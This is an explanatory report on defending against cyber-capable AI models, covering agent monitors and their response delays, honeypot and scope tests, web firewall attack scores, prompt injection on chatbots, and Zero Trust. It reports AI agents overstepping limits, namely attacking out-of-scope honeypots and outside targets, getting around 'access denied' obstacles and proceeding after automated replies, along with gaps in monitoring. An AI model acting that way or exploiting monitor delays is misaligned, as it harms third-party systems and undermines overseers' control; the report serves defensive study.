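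The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance. The agent can therefore work without waiting, but it may do damage before the monitor pauses or ends the task. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the monitor may also miss some unauthorised behaviour. If an agent acts every five seconds and the monitor takes 30 seconds to respond, for example, the agent can take about six more actions. That delay may be acceptable during a long intrusion, when stopping the agent early prevents most of the harm, but it is much worse if the agent's next action is to delete a database.

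Codex also has an automatic review system in which a second model checks certain commands that an agent tries to run outside its sandbox. It checks them before they run and can block them. This review covers fewer actions than the monitor but does not have the same delay. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident did not use it. OpenAI later ran the review on a set of agent records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

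Business customers can have the monitor's alerts sent to their security teams. OpenAI cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a task, partly because it has promised not to retain some customers' data. A security team may therefore have to work out from its own logs whether the agent did anything wrong.

OpenAI now monitors all internal training runs and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. An agent could still keep working for an hour after detection if both steps take the full time. OpenAI is developing a way to stop evaluations automatically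 if nobody responds.

OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so an unfamiliar failure would be a harder test. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted on the earlier ones.

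Astra's reasoning is also shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and often leaves out evidence that would help a monitor. In OpenAI's standard tests, monitors that read both reasoning and actions generally performed worse on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that read only actions performed better. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target as part of a test, a monitor with access to the full record detected every successful attack. Subtler behaviour is harder to detect than such obvious attacks, because a harmful choice can look like an honest mistake.

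### Tests of whether models stay within their task

OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack systems outside its task. OpenAI assigned the model some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted honeypots (decoy targets) in the surrounding test infrastructure. Breaking into a honeypot took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave the honeypots alone, even if it repeatedly fails at its task.

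GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits honeypots in 56% of runs, and Astra attacked them in none. In a slightly updated September version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypots in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna attacked them in 19.7%, while Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made no attempts. Astra also solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs, so it did not avoid the honeypots simply by giving up every time.

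OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots like these, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra's result is therefore evidence that this training carried over to a new situation. But the test covers only two planted services, and even a model that made no attempts in 300 independent runs, for example, could still have a true rate of about 1%. Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test, and the question of whether the task was deliberately impossible often came up in Astra's reasoning.

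The 56% figure is also a poor estimate of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves for customers, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult tasks, told the model to develop exploits and left its production safeguards off. In a related experiment, using ChatGPT's harness (its software and instructions) reduced attacks on surrounding infrastructure more than 100-fold. The harness can therefore affect whether an agent stays within its task, as well as how well it performs.

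Astra did less well when the boundary was an ordinary obstacle at work, such as an "access denied" message. It tried to get around the obstacle in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the controls that would probably stop many attempts. Still, an agent that tries to get around such obstacles could cause serious trouble on a network with badly configured permissions.

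The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra sometimes went beyond its task. The institute's test, described in OpenAI's system card for Astra, simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real systems.

When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some cases, it created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. When the institute made the ban on internet access more explicit, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

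In a subset of runs where Astra was more likely to exceed the limits of its task, its reasoning always considered what was in scope, but it still often went further. Astra often asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A harness that automatically tells an agent to continue could therefore undermine the safeguard of asking first. It would be safer for the harness to stop and wait for a person.

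Astra also often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, these results are much less worrying. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their task. An agent's belief that its environment is simulated therefore does not reliably protect real targets.

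Clear instructions made a large difference and take almost no effort to write. Anyone who gives an agent security work should list the systems it may touch and say whether it may use the internet. Even so, at a rate of 0.4%, an organisation that ran 10,000 similar tasks could expect about 40 attacks on systems outside the tasks' scope. An agent that does not need the internet should have no route to it, including through services it uses for other things.

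## How web traffic is scored for attacks

An organisation attacked by an AI agent can inspect only the traffic that reaches it. Many organisations do this with a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that reads each request to a website and may block it before it reaches the application.

A request contains an address, some headers (technical details such as the type of browser) and often a body, such as the contents of a form. An attacker can put harmful content in any of these. Three kinds of attack are especially common:

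- SQL injection: text that the site mistakenly passes to its database as a command
- cross-site scripting (XSS): code that ends up on the site's pages and runs in other visitors' browsers
- remote code execution (RCE): input that makes the server itself run the attacker's commands

### Signature rules and attacks that change

The traditional way to catch these is a signature rule, a pattern that matches text from known attacks. Cloudflare has more than 700 active signature rules. Its analysts usually release new ones weekly, and sooner when a serious flaw is discovered.

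A model can write thousands of versions of one exploit, but a single signature will catch many of them because they match the same pattern. Cloudflare considers adaptation the bigger problem. If an attacker tells a model that a firewall is in the way, the model will send a request, check whether the firewall blocked it, and rewrite the attack until a version gets through. Skilled people have long done this by hand, but a model can do it faster and against many sites at once.

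Defenders can respond with new rules, but attackers have a head start. After a serious flaw was discovered in Log4j, a widely used piece of Java software, Cloudflare had to keep updating its rules for several days as attackers varied their requests. Its standard time from a working demonstration of an attack to a live rule has been 12 hours, which it no longer considers fast enough. A finished rule reaches its whole network in under 30 seconds, so nearly all the delay comes before deployment.

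A hastily written rule can also block legitimate users. On a support site where customers submit formatted text, an ordinary ticket may contain the same markup as an XSS attack. Cloudflare labels each signature as high or medium confidence and leaves the medium ones off by default because they may match legitimate traffic. The same concern affected a November 2026 emergency release for a flaw called Java4Shell. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists six new signatures released in log mode, which records matching requests but lets them through. Site owners could switch them to blocking if they accepted the risk of false positives.

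Firewalls' default rules may miss many attacks even when the flaw is public. Miggo, a security company, tested exploits for known vulnerabilities and found that 52% got past the default rules. Miggo sells a product that writes extra rules and says this raises coverage above 91%, so it benefits when the defaults test poorly.

### What the attack score learns from

To catch rewritten attacks, Cloudflare uses the WAF Attack Score, a machine-learned score from 1 to 99 where a low number means a likely attack. Other companies' scales can run the opposite way. In F5's *Understanding Risk Score*, a higher likelihood score means a more likely attack. F5 also multiplies likelihood by potential damage to get a risk score, much like the p × H in the rule for deciding when to block. Cloudflare's score covers only likelihood, so the site owner has to consider the damage separately.

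The training data included millions of attacks that Cloudflare's signature firewall had correctly caught, according to Cloudflare's *Stop attacks before they are known* (2022). The model is meant to improve on the firewall's signatures, and it can learn more general features than the particular text they match, such as how the pieces of a database command fit together. A rewritten attack that no longer matches a signature may still share these features with the training examples.

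Cloudflare's *Improving the accuracy of our machine learning WAF* (2022) describes a system that cleans up each raw request, splits it into small pieces and turns their structure and statistics into numbers. A model learns which numbers go with each type of attack and which go with harmless traffic. The model has to be fairly simple because it must score every request without delaying it, and Cloudflare was handling 32 million requests a second when it launched the system in 2022.

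Harmless text that happens to look like an attack was a serious difficulty. Cloudflare's engineers generated large amounts of it, for example by inserting words that often appear in attacks into ordinary content. They also made random strings of increasing complexity, which they could safely label as harmless because a random string is almost never a working attack. A model trained on this material cannot do well by reacting to suspicious words alone. Cloudflare reported these results:

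| Measure | Without generated data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless samples classified correctly | 17% | 100% (rounded) |
| Average F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms (1 is best) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Attacks recognised in test sets from customers | about 91% | about 97.5% |
| False positives on generated text | from 1 in 50 to every sample | about 1 in 100,000 |

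These are Cloudflare's own figures, and they are four years old. Cloudflare used generated samples for both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from the model having trained on the same kind of material it was tested on. The 97.5% is more informative because the test sets came from customers and consisted mainly of SQL injection and XSS attacks that the signature rules had not blocked. None of the figures is a false-positive rate on customers' everyday traffic. Cloudflare did say that files containing real SQL or JavaScript remained a major source of false positives. That would matter to any site where programmers share code.

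Because the model is trained on the signature firewall's decisions, an unusual attack that the rules miss may be labelled as harmless in the training data, a problem Cloudflare acknowledges. The model then learns to treat similar attacks as harmless. It is therefore likely to be good at detecting variations on familiar attacks and worse at detecting attacks unlike anything the rules have caught.

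### From a request to a decision

Suppose a customer searches an online bookshop for "select poems from the union years". The words "select", "from" and "union" appear in database commands, so a crude keyword filter might block the search. Another visitor's search contains part of a real database command, encoded to disguise it.

Cloudflare's system first decodes the text, since it recognises several common encodings anywhere in a request. The model then produces separate scores for SQL injection, XSS and RCE, and the system combines them into a global score. The global score is not a sum, because the three scores are related. The customer's search contains suspicious words but is not put together like a command, so it should score high, perhaps 90. The disguised command might get 5 for SQL injection and a global score of 8. (These scores are made up.)

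Cloudflare's *WAF attack score*, the product's documentation, divides the global score into four bands:

| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | Attack |
| 21–50 | Likely attack |
| 51–80 | Likely clean |
| 81–99 | Clean |

The score blocks nothing until the site owner writes a rule that uses it. Cloudflare recommends starting with a rule that blocks any request scoring 20 or less, and watching the results closely for the first few days. The owner can also only log these requests at first, and later change the rule to block them or to send visitors a challenge, a test meant to be hard for automated programs. In the bookshop example, the recommended rule would block the disguised command and let the customer's search through.

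Customers on the Enterprise plan can choose any threshold and use the separate scores for each attack type. Business customers get only the band name, so they can block everything in "Attack" but cannot lower the threshold to 15 if the rule blocks legitimate visitors.

Cloudflare advises against blocking every request that scores below 50, because the "Likely attack" band can include legitimate requests. AI providers face the same trade-off when they set a blocking threshold, but with attack scores each site owner can choose a different threshold for each part of a site. A score of 35 may not justify any action on the bookshop's public search page, but it probably does on the administrators' login page if the visitor appears to be a program.

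The system assigns a score of 100 to requests it skips, so a rule that blocks only low scores will let them through. Detections can also fail. Since October 2026, site owners have been able to write rules for requests on which the attack score or another detection reports a failure, according to Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026). A bank might block these requests, while a news site would probably let them through to stay available.

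### Attacks on flaws that are not yet public

Cloudflare says its model detects new variants of vulnerabilities "before they're publicly known". Its *Glossary* makes a similar claim in defining the attack score. The argument is that a new attack almost always rearranges patterns from the model's training data.

This is plausible for a new flaw that attackers exploit in a familiar way. If a shop's software has an undisclosed SQL injection flaw, an attack on it will still contain something like a database command, which the model may recognise without any information about the flaw. The argument is much weaker for an attack that depends on a peculiarity of one program and does not resemble earlier attacks. The newest AI models are getting better at finding the flaws that make such attacks possible.

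Cloudflare's 2022 announcement gives the example of a critical flaw in Apache Commons Text, a Java library. The managed rules did not immediately block the attack, but the model gave it a very low score. This is good evidence that the score can work before a signature exists, but not that it can detect attacks before a flaw is disclosed, because Cloudflare's account starts on 13 October 2022, the day it says the flaw was identified. The attack was also quite similar to the Log4j attacks, which Cloudflare had already tuned the model to detect. In both cases, the software expands a specially written piece of text and ends up running a command.

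The June 2026 post describes how Cloudflare's customers were protected from a flaw called React2Shell hours before the official advisory, but that protection came from a managed rule, not the attack score. Cloudflare says its relationships sometimes let it release a rule before a flaw becomes public, so early warning may explain this success better than machine learning does.

A proper test would run attacks on newly disclosed flaws through a version of the model that predates each disclosure. It would count how many attacks the model caught and how many harmless requests it flagged at the same threshold. Cloudflare's post gives neither number. Until somebody publishes both, site owners should treat the score as temporary protection before a signature arrives, and still install fixes quickly.

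### Allowing only valid requests

Another approach, called positive security, is to describe what a valid request looks like and reject everything else. It works best for APIs, because their requests follow a strict format. Cloudflare's product, API Shield, takes this format from the API's definition or learns it from real traffic.

A bank's API for transfers might accept only a ten-digit account number and an amount between 0.01 and 10,000. A model could write a million SQL injection attacks for the account field, and the API would reject them all because none would be a ten-digit number. Rewriting an attack would not get it through, and the defender would not need to have seen it before. Cloudflare concludes that this approach "neutralizes the advantage of frontier AI models" because it lets through only validated traffic.

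Many fields cannot be restricted to a narrow format. A product review, a delivery note or a person's name has to allow a wide range of text, and an attack may fit within that range.

A request can also be valid in form and still abuse the application's logic. Suppose a customer asks for invoice 1042. The request looks the same whether the invoice belongs to that customer or to somebody else, and only the application can check. If the programmer forgot that check, an attacker can read other people's invoices with requests that fit the API's definition. Other mistakes might let a customer use a discount code twice or skip the payment step. A capable model can look for these mistakes by reading an API's documentation and reasoning about how its functions interact, so validation does not remove the advantage it gives an attacker.

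Cloudflare's March 2026 post on attack detection gives a similar example. A request to export data may be a standard administrative task, but it is a serious problem if the response contains 5,000 credit card numbers. In October, Cloudflare (2026) introduced a feature that compares each request with its response, and said it finds successful exploits and data exposure that inspecting requests alone can miss. This addresses part of the problem. Cloudflare's plan in March was for the feature to report suspicious responses first and add blocking later, and a report arrives after the data has left. Somebody who takes one invoice at a time may not produce a suspicious response at all.

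In September, Cloudflare (2026) extended positive security with Application Profiles, which learns the structure of a site's requests and identifies deviations. Cloudflare says this helps reduce the attack surface, meaning the number of ways an attacker can get in, which is a more reasonable claim than that it neutralises the attacker's advantage. Because the system learns from live traffic, it may treat attacks as normal if they occur during the learning period. It may also reject legitimate requests that are too rare for it to have learned, such as an annual tax filing.

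*WAPP* (2026) studies a system that learns these rules from live traffic. It tests whether the learned rules block attacks that have already got past a standard set of signatures, and it reports false positives separately. Anyone buying such a system should ask for both results, preferably for traffic like their own.

### Bot scores

Cloudflare also scores every request for how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person. This bot score is based on the visitor's behaviour, signs that the browser is genuine or fake, and connection patterns that Cloudflare already associates with abuse. Many automated visitors are harmless, including search engines, monitoring services and the AI assistants that some customers use to shop. A person can also type an attack by hand and get a good bot score. The bot score is therefore useful alongside the attack score but is a poor substitute for it.

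The bot system's main value against cyber-capable models is that it can limit how many times they try. Suppose each rewritten attack has a 0.5% chance of getting past the other layers, and the chances are independent. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the bot system cuts the attacker off after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. But an attacker who can return undetected under nine new network addresses can still make all 200 attempts. The calculation understates the attacker's chances, because a model that learns from each block should do better on later attempts than on its first.

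In August 2026, Cloudflare added a bot-detection engine that changes its rules during an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026) explains that the engine trains continuously on live traffic and produces narrow, short-lived rules. This is a sensible response to attackers who adapt, because the rules may have changed by the time they work out what the system blocks. Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also says that the engine makes automated attacks too expensive to sustain. Showing this would require evidence about attackers' costs, which AI has been lowering quickly.

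### Scoring prompts to AI features

Many websites now have AI features, such as chatbots that answer customers' questions. These are hard to protect with positive security, because a chatbot has to accept almost any text. The main attack on them is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text intended to make the AI follow the attacker's instructions instead of the site owner's. For example, an attacker might try to get a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address.

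Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps follows the same reasoning as the WAF Attack Score: it scores how closely each prompt resembles a real attack, rather than comparing it with a list of known malicious prompts. Separate detectors check for personal information, unsafe topics and topics the site owner chooses. Cloudflare also offers token counting for AI requests so that owners can limit heavy use.

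These detectors score prompts to protect the site's own AI feature, whereas the misuse classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run are meant to detect users who want a model's help to attack someone else. A prompt such as "Write an exploit for this browser" is a clear warning sign for a provider, but it poses little threat to a shop's chatbot that can only look up opening hours.

Prompt scoring checks visitors' requests, so it does not catch malicious instructions in emails or web pages that the chatbot fetches itself. Cloudflare's June post gives no detection or false-positive rates for prompt scoring, so a site owner would have to measure them. Whatever the rates are, the owner can limit the damage by giving the chatbot access to very little, for example by blocking it from customer records so that it cannot leak them.

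### Independent studies of firewalls

Outside researchers often study ModSecurity, a free firewall, with the Core Rule Set, a public collection of signatures from the non-profit organisation OWASP. They can run it themselves and read every rule. Each rule that matches a request adds points according to its severity:

total = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Here r is 1 if a rule matches and 0 otherwise, and s is the number of points for that rule. The firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold.

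*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this firewall, with a threshold of 5, on 249 cases.

| Type of case | Flagged by ModSecurity |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 113 of 117 (96.6%) |
| Harmless cases that resemble attacks | 45 of 57 (78.9%) |
| Ordinary harmless cases | 15 of 75 (20.0%) |

The firewall caught nearly every attack but was poor at telling attacks from harmless text that looked similar. The harmless cases were probably harder to classify than typical traffic, since a site that blocked one in five ordinary visitors would soon switch its firewall off. The sample is also small, at 75 cases, so the true false-positive rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 12% to 30%.

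The study also tested four large language models, which detected 94.9% to 98.3% of the attacks. The difference from ModSecurity is too small to mean much in a test of this size. Language models would also be hard to run on every request. *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025) describes even adding ordinary machine-learning models to working firewalls as an unsolved problem, because of the delay and computing power involved.

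Machine learning may be more useful for combining existing rules. *ModSec-Learn* (2024) argues that experts set the severity points by judgement, without looking at the site's legitimate traffic, and that some rules are redundant or interfere with each other. It keeps the rules but has a model learn each rule's points from examples. This raised the detection rate by more than 45% compared with plain ModSecurity, at a false-positive rate of 1%. However, that false-positive rate is too high for blocking on a busy site, and the improvement might be smaller at a lower one.

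The related *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), which covers only SQL injection, trains the model on attacks altered to avoid detection and reports that this improves robustness against such attacks by up to 85%. It also increased ordinary detection by up to 30% while discarding up to half of the rules. These figures are the best results, and an attacker in 2026 with a capable AI model may find alterations that the training did not include.

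Training a classifier on more AI-generated attacks does not necessarily help it detect attacks. Gabbireddy (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, used language models to disguise XSS attacks and ran them in a browser to check that they still behaved as intended. Adding these attacks to a classifier's training data did not improve its detection. The study covers only one setting, and Cloudflare found in 2022 that language models were very good at generating new attacks. But a company that says it trains its firewall on AI-generated attacks still needs to show that this improved detection.

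The browser check also matters for attack studies, because changing an attack enough to get past a firewall may break it, and a broken attack does no harm. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) therefore tests its AI-generated attacks on a real database as well as on ten firewalls, including Cloudflare's and Amazon's. *WAMM* cites earlier research in which corrupted or altered attacks got past common firewalls up to 79% of the time. That figure is also a maximum, not an average, but it is much higher than the few per cent of attacks that ModSecurity missed in the fixed test of 249 cases. A firewall's score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who keeps changing them.

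Outside evidence on Cloudflare's firewall is more limited. The tests in SecureIQLab's *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) mostly used attack techniques OWASP had already identified, and they predate today's cyber-capable models. Cloudflare has since used AI models as adaptive attackers against its firewall, and its *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they found gaps worth fixing. In October, Cloudflare (2026) also invited outside researchers, as part of its bug bounty programme, to try to bypass the firewall.

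## How Zero Trust limits what an intruder can reach

An attack that gets past a web firewall usually gives the attacker one foothold, such as a web server or an employee's login. The damage depends on what the attacker can reach from there. On a flat internal network, where any machine can connect to any other, the attacker may be able to reach nearly everything. Zero Trust puts a check in front of each internal system, so an intruder who gets into one system has to pass another check to enter the next.

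### How the check works

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published the usual reference design. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, divide the work among three components:

- The policy enforcement point stands between users and a resource, such as an application or a database. It opens, monitors and closes connections.
- The policy engine decides whether to allow each connection.
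- The policy administrator carries out the decision by instructing the enforcement point, and issues any temporary credential the connection needs.

Suppose a payroll clerk opens the payroll application on a company laptop. Software on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine looks up what the clerk's account may use and checks the laptop against company records for problems such as missing security updates. It also checks what the application requires, such as a second proof of identity. Depending on the design, it may consider the time, the location, the clerk's usual behaviour and reports of current attacks. If the engine approves the request, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and a gateway in front of the application. The connection closes when the clerk finishes, when the session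 times out or in response to a security alert.

The approval covers one application for one session. If the clerk then tries to open the customer database, the engine decides again and should refuse, because payroll work does not require that database. An intruder using the clerk's account and laptop should get the same refusal.

Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain a trusted area. Passengers go through security once, and everyone near the gates is then trusted. A flat network treats its users similarly. The goal of Zero Trust is to shrink the trusted area, ideally to a single resource, by moving the check as close to that resource as possible.

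An engine that uses past behaviour in its decisions also works partly as an attack score. If the clerk's account normally opens twenty records a day and suddenly requests thousands, the engine can refuse the request even though the login is valid. Like any other score, it can produce false positives, since the clerk may just be preparing the annual accounts.

### How far one stolen login reaches

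Suppose a company has 200 internal applications. On a flat network with no further checks, one stolen employee login reaches all 200. If the company sets a policy for each application and the employee needs only 15, the thief reaches those 15, a reduction of more than 90%. An administrator's login with access to 120 applications would still give the thief all 120, a reduction of 40%. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to target accounts with access to whatever they want to steal.

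Few real networks are as open as the flat one in this example, because most applications have their own login page. But someone who can connect to an application can also attack flaws in its software, sometimes without logging in. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model found such a flaw in a widely used open-source database. An attacker with network access to a vulnerable server could use the flaw to run commands on it. An enforcement point in front of the server would refuse a stranger's connection before the exploit could reach the database.

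An intruder may also be able to use the 15 applications to gain further access. Suppose each one has an independent 2% chance of containing something that would give an intruder administrator access, such as a stored password or an exploitable flaw. An intruder who can reach 15 applications has a 26% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.98¹⁵). If the intruder can reach all 200, the chance is 98%.

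Now suppose a better model can find a way to escalate privileges in 10% of applications instead of 2%. The intruder with access to 15 applications then has a 79% chance of succeeding in at least one. Cutting the employee's access to 5 applications would lower that to 41%. So per-application policy works best when the applications are fairly secure, and it is less effective against a model that is good at finding flaws. Companies can partly make up for this by granting far fewer permissions.

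### Cloudflare's internal applications

Cloudflare uses Zero Trust for every internal application and checks identity and policy on each request an employee makes. It reports that when an engineer released a misconfigured internal tool, these checks limited the exposure to the tool itself. On a flat network, the mistake would have exposed everything on the same segment.

This is a fair example of the design limiting the effects of a mistake. But Cloudflare does not describe an attack on the tool, so the case does not show how well the design would limit an intruder who is looking for a way from one system to the next.

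The tool also revealed that per-application policies leave a gap, because an engineer in a hurry can release an application without one. Cloudflare later built a feature called Require Access Protection, which keeps new or misconfigured applications unreachable until somebody sets an access policy. If an engineer now forgets the policy, colleagues will notice and complain that they can't open the application. Previously, the mistake left the application exposed and might have gone unnoticed for months.

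Cloudflare also shares one identity provider, the service that verifies logins, across all its accounts. Each new account gets single sign-on automatically, and the teams that receive the shared connection cannot edit it. Each account still applies its own access policies to the verified identity. Teams have far fewer chances to set up logins badly, which is especially useful now that more employees are building internal tools quickly. However, this setup also makes all the accounts rely heavily on one service.

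When a finding by Cloudflare's internal testers leads to a change, they rerun the same scenario on the new version to confirm that the gap has closed. Cloudflare gives no figures for how often the testers succeed or how far they typically get.

### Evidence from demonstrations and a real cloud environment

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) presents 19 sample implementations, which the institute built with 24 vendors. The results are functional demonstrations, which show a buyer whether products from different companies can work together to allow the right connections and refuse the wrong ones. They are weak evidence about security, because a system can refuse every request it should in a demonstration and still contain a flaw that a determined attacker would find.

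The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a more demanding test of permissions on a copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, in which staff used several AI models to look for weaknesses in the cloud environment. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but contained no real data. The exercise assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

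One model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user get into other users' workloads and data without any action by the victims. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the problem.

Every Zero Trust system relies on the permissions on paper matching what people can actually do. AISI does not describe its platform as a Zero Trust system, but the exercise tested this match and found that it did not hold, even in an organisation with its own security and cyber teams. An administrator who looked up the researcher's account would have seen modest permissions. In the 200-application example, the equivalent would be a login that officially opens 15 applications but in practice opens many more.

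A basic commercial alerting system on the platform flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated failed attempts to take on other credentials. Those failed attempts are a good argument for refusing access at many points, since a monitor can count each refusal.

### AI agents against simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated company networks cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI reported that by May, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones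 in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

These ranges were easy targets because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI still listed the same gaps in July. The results show what happens after an intruder gets into a weakly defended network, which is the situation Zero Trust should prevent, but they give little evidence about a network that has it.

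AISI built Zero Energy as a harder target, and both Astra models solved it in every completed run. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Antipov's Russian-language report, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted when it built its harder ranges, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That seems the right response, since a company that rated a full network compromise as unlikely because it takes a skilled team several weeks should reassess that risk.

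Zero Energy is less informative about which controls are worth having. AISI ran several models on one network, so the results show how the models differ but not how much any control slowed them down. Measuring the effect of Zero Trust directly would mean running the same attacker on the same network twice, once with per-application rules and once without.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026) comes somewhat closer, with two simulated networks that differ in layout. An unopposed AI attacker took about 4 hours to compromise the simpler network and about 48 hours to compromise the other, which divided its systems among several organisations and network segments. When AI defenders were added, the attackers won every contest on the simpler network and lost every contest on the segmented one. *Synthetic APTs* concludes that AI agents "have not yet overcome" segmentation.

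The conclusion is too strong. An attacker with 48 hours did overcome the segmentation, and many companies would not notice an intruder within two days. The networks probably also differed in other ways, so segmentation may not explain the whole twelvefold gap. The study is also from June, before either Astra model came out. Its lasting value is in showing that dividing the network slowed the attacker, which helped because a defender was there to use the extra time.

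*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could harden machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

| Simulated network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of 6 and 30 machines | Captured every target | Captured none, under the best defensive strategy |
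| Military intelligence network, 16 machines | Took over all 16 | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45% fewer machines and moved a third as fast |

These are large effects, but the tests on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, so a slower attacker might have got further. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security agents or cyber ranges, so they have an interest in the result. The experiment also tested active defence rather than Zero Trust. The two overlap, because closing unneeded services and changing passwords reduces what an intruder can reach.

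In the study, a smaller model designed to run on a company's own hardware detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the larger model did. But it did not replace the stolen credentials, so they kept working, and it locked itself out of a system. The attacker ended up with 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

One of the study's strategies gave a single defending agent full control of every machine so that it could apply the same policy everywhere. This is convenient, but it creates the kind of account Zero Trust is meant to avoid, because an intruder who took over that agent would control the whole network.

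### Hardened systems and Zero Trust

Hardening makes a system more difficult to break, for example by installing fixes, removing unneeded features and isolating risky processes. Zero Trust controls who can connect to the system. An organisation can have either without the other. A fully hardened database on a flat network will still give data to an intruder who has a valid login. An unpatched database behind a strict enforcement point is easy to exploit, but only for the few people who can reach it.

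Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, with success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is good news for organisations that keep their systems in excellent condition. However, the challenges test whether a model can break a product, not how far it could then travel through a company, so the result is not evidence for Zero Trust.

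The finding has limits even as evidence for hardening. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two organisations tested different products and may have set different standards for "hardened". OpenAI's result shows that hardening can fail, so it makes sense to plan for what an intruder could reach when it does.

### Stolen sessions

Zero Trust cannot do much about an intruder who looks exactly like an authorised user. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker with the credentials and company laptop of someone in human resources, who may still open the employee database because the account has permission to. A second login factor makes the account harder to take over, but it does not help once the attacker controls a session that has already passed the check.

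Shorter sessions limit the damage from a stolen session. If employees log in once every eight hours, a thief who copies a session at a random moment can use it for four hours on average. If the system requires a new check every 30 minutes, the average falls to 15 minutes. Employees would resent such frequent checks, so companies usually reserve them for sensitive systems. Shorter sessions also don't help against malicious software that stays on the laptop, because it can use the new session once the employee logs in again.

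### Flaws in the gatekeepers

The policy engine and the policy administrator control every connection, so an attacker who takes over either one can approve connections that the rules forbid. An honest administrator can do similar harm by editing the wrong rule. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to these components. The list of access rules also needs protection, because an attacker can use it to identify the most valuable accounts to steal.

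The identity provider is a similar risk. If a flaw lets an attacker log in as any user, the policy engine will receive convincing evidence of a false identity and treat the attacker as that user, even though it is applying its rules correctly. Checks on the device may still stop the attacker, which is a good reason not to base access on identity alone.

Enforcement points are also software that an attacker can break. Astra broke one of the three outbound proxies in OpenAI's sandbox tests. Those proxies control what leaves a network rather than who enters an application, so the result does not apply exactly to access gateways. But a gateway that faces the internet and controls access to every internal application is a very attractive target, and capable models will look for flaws in it. Companies should install fixes for these products before almost anything else.

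Central control also makes failures more disruptive. If the policy engine or the policy administrator goes offline, employees may be unable to open anything, even without an attack. Running copies of both in several places reduces this risk. Some companies may also want an emergency way in, which needs at least as much protection as the normal one.

### Old systems and broad permissions

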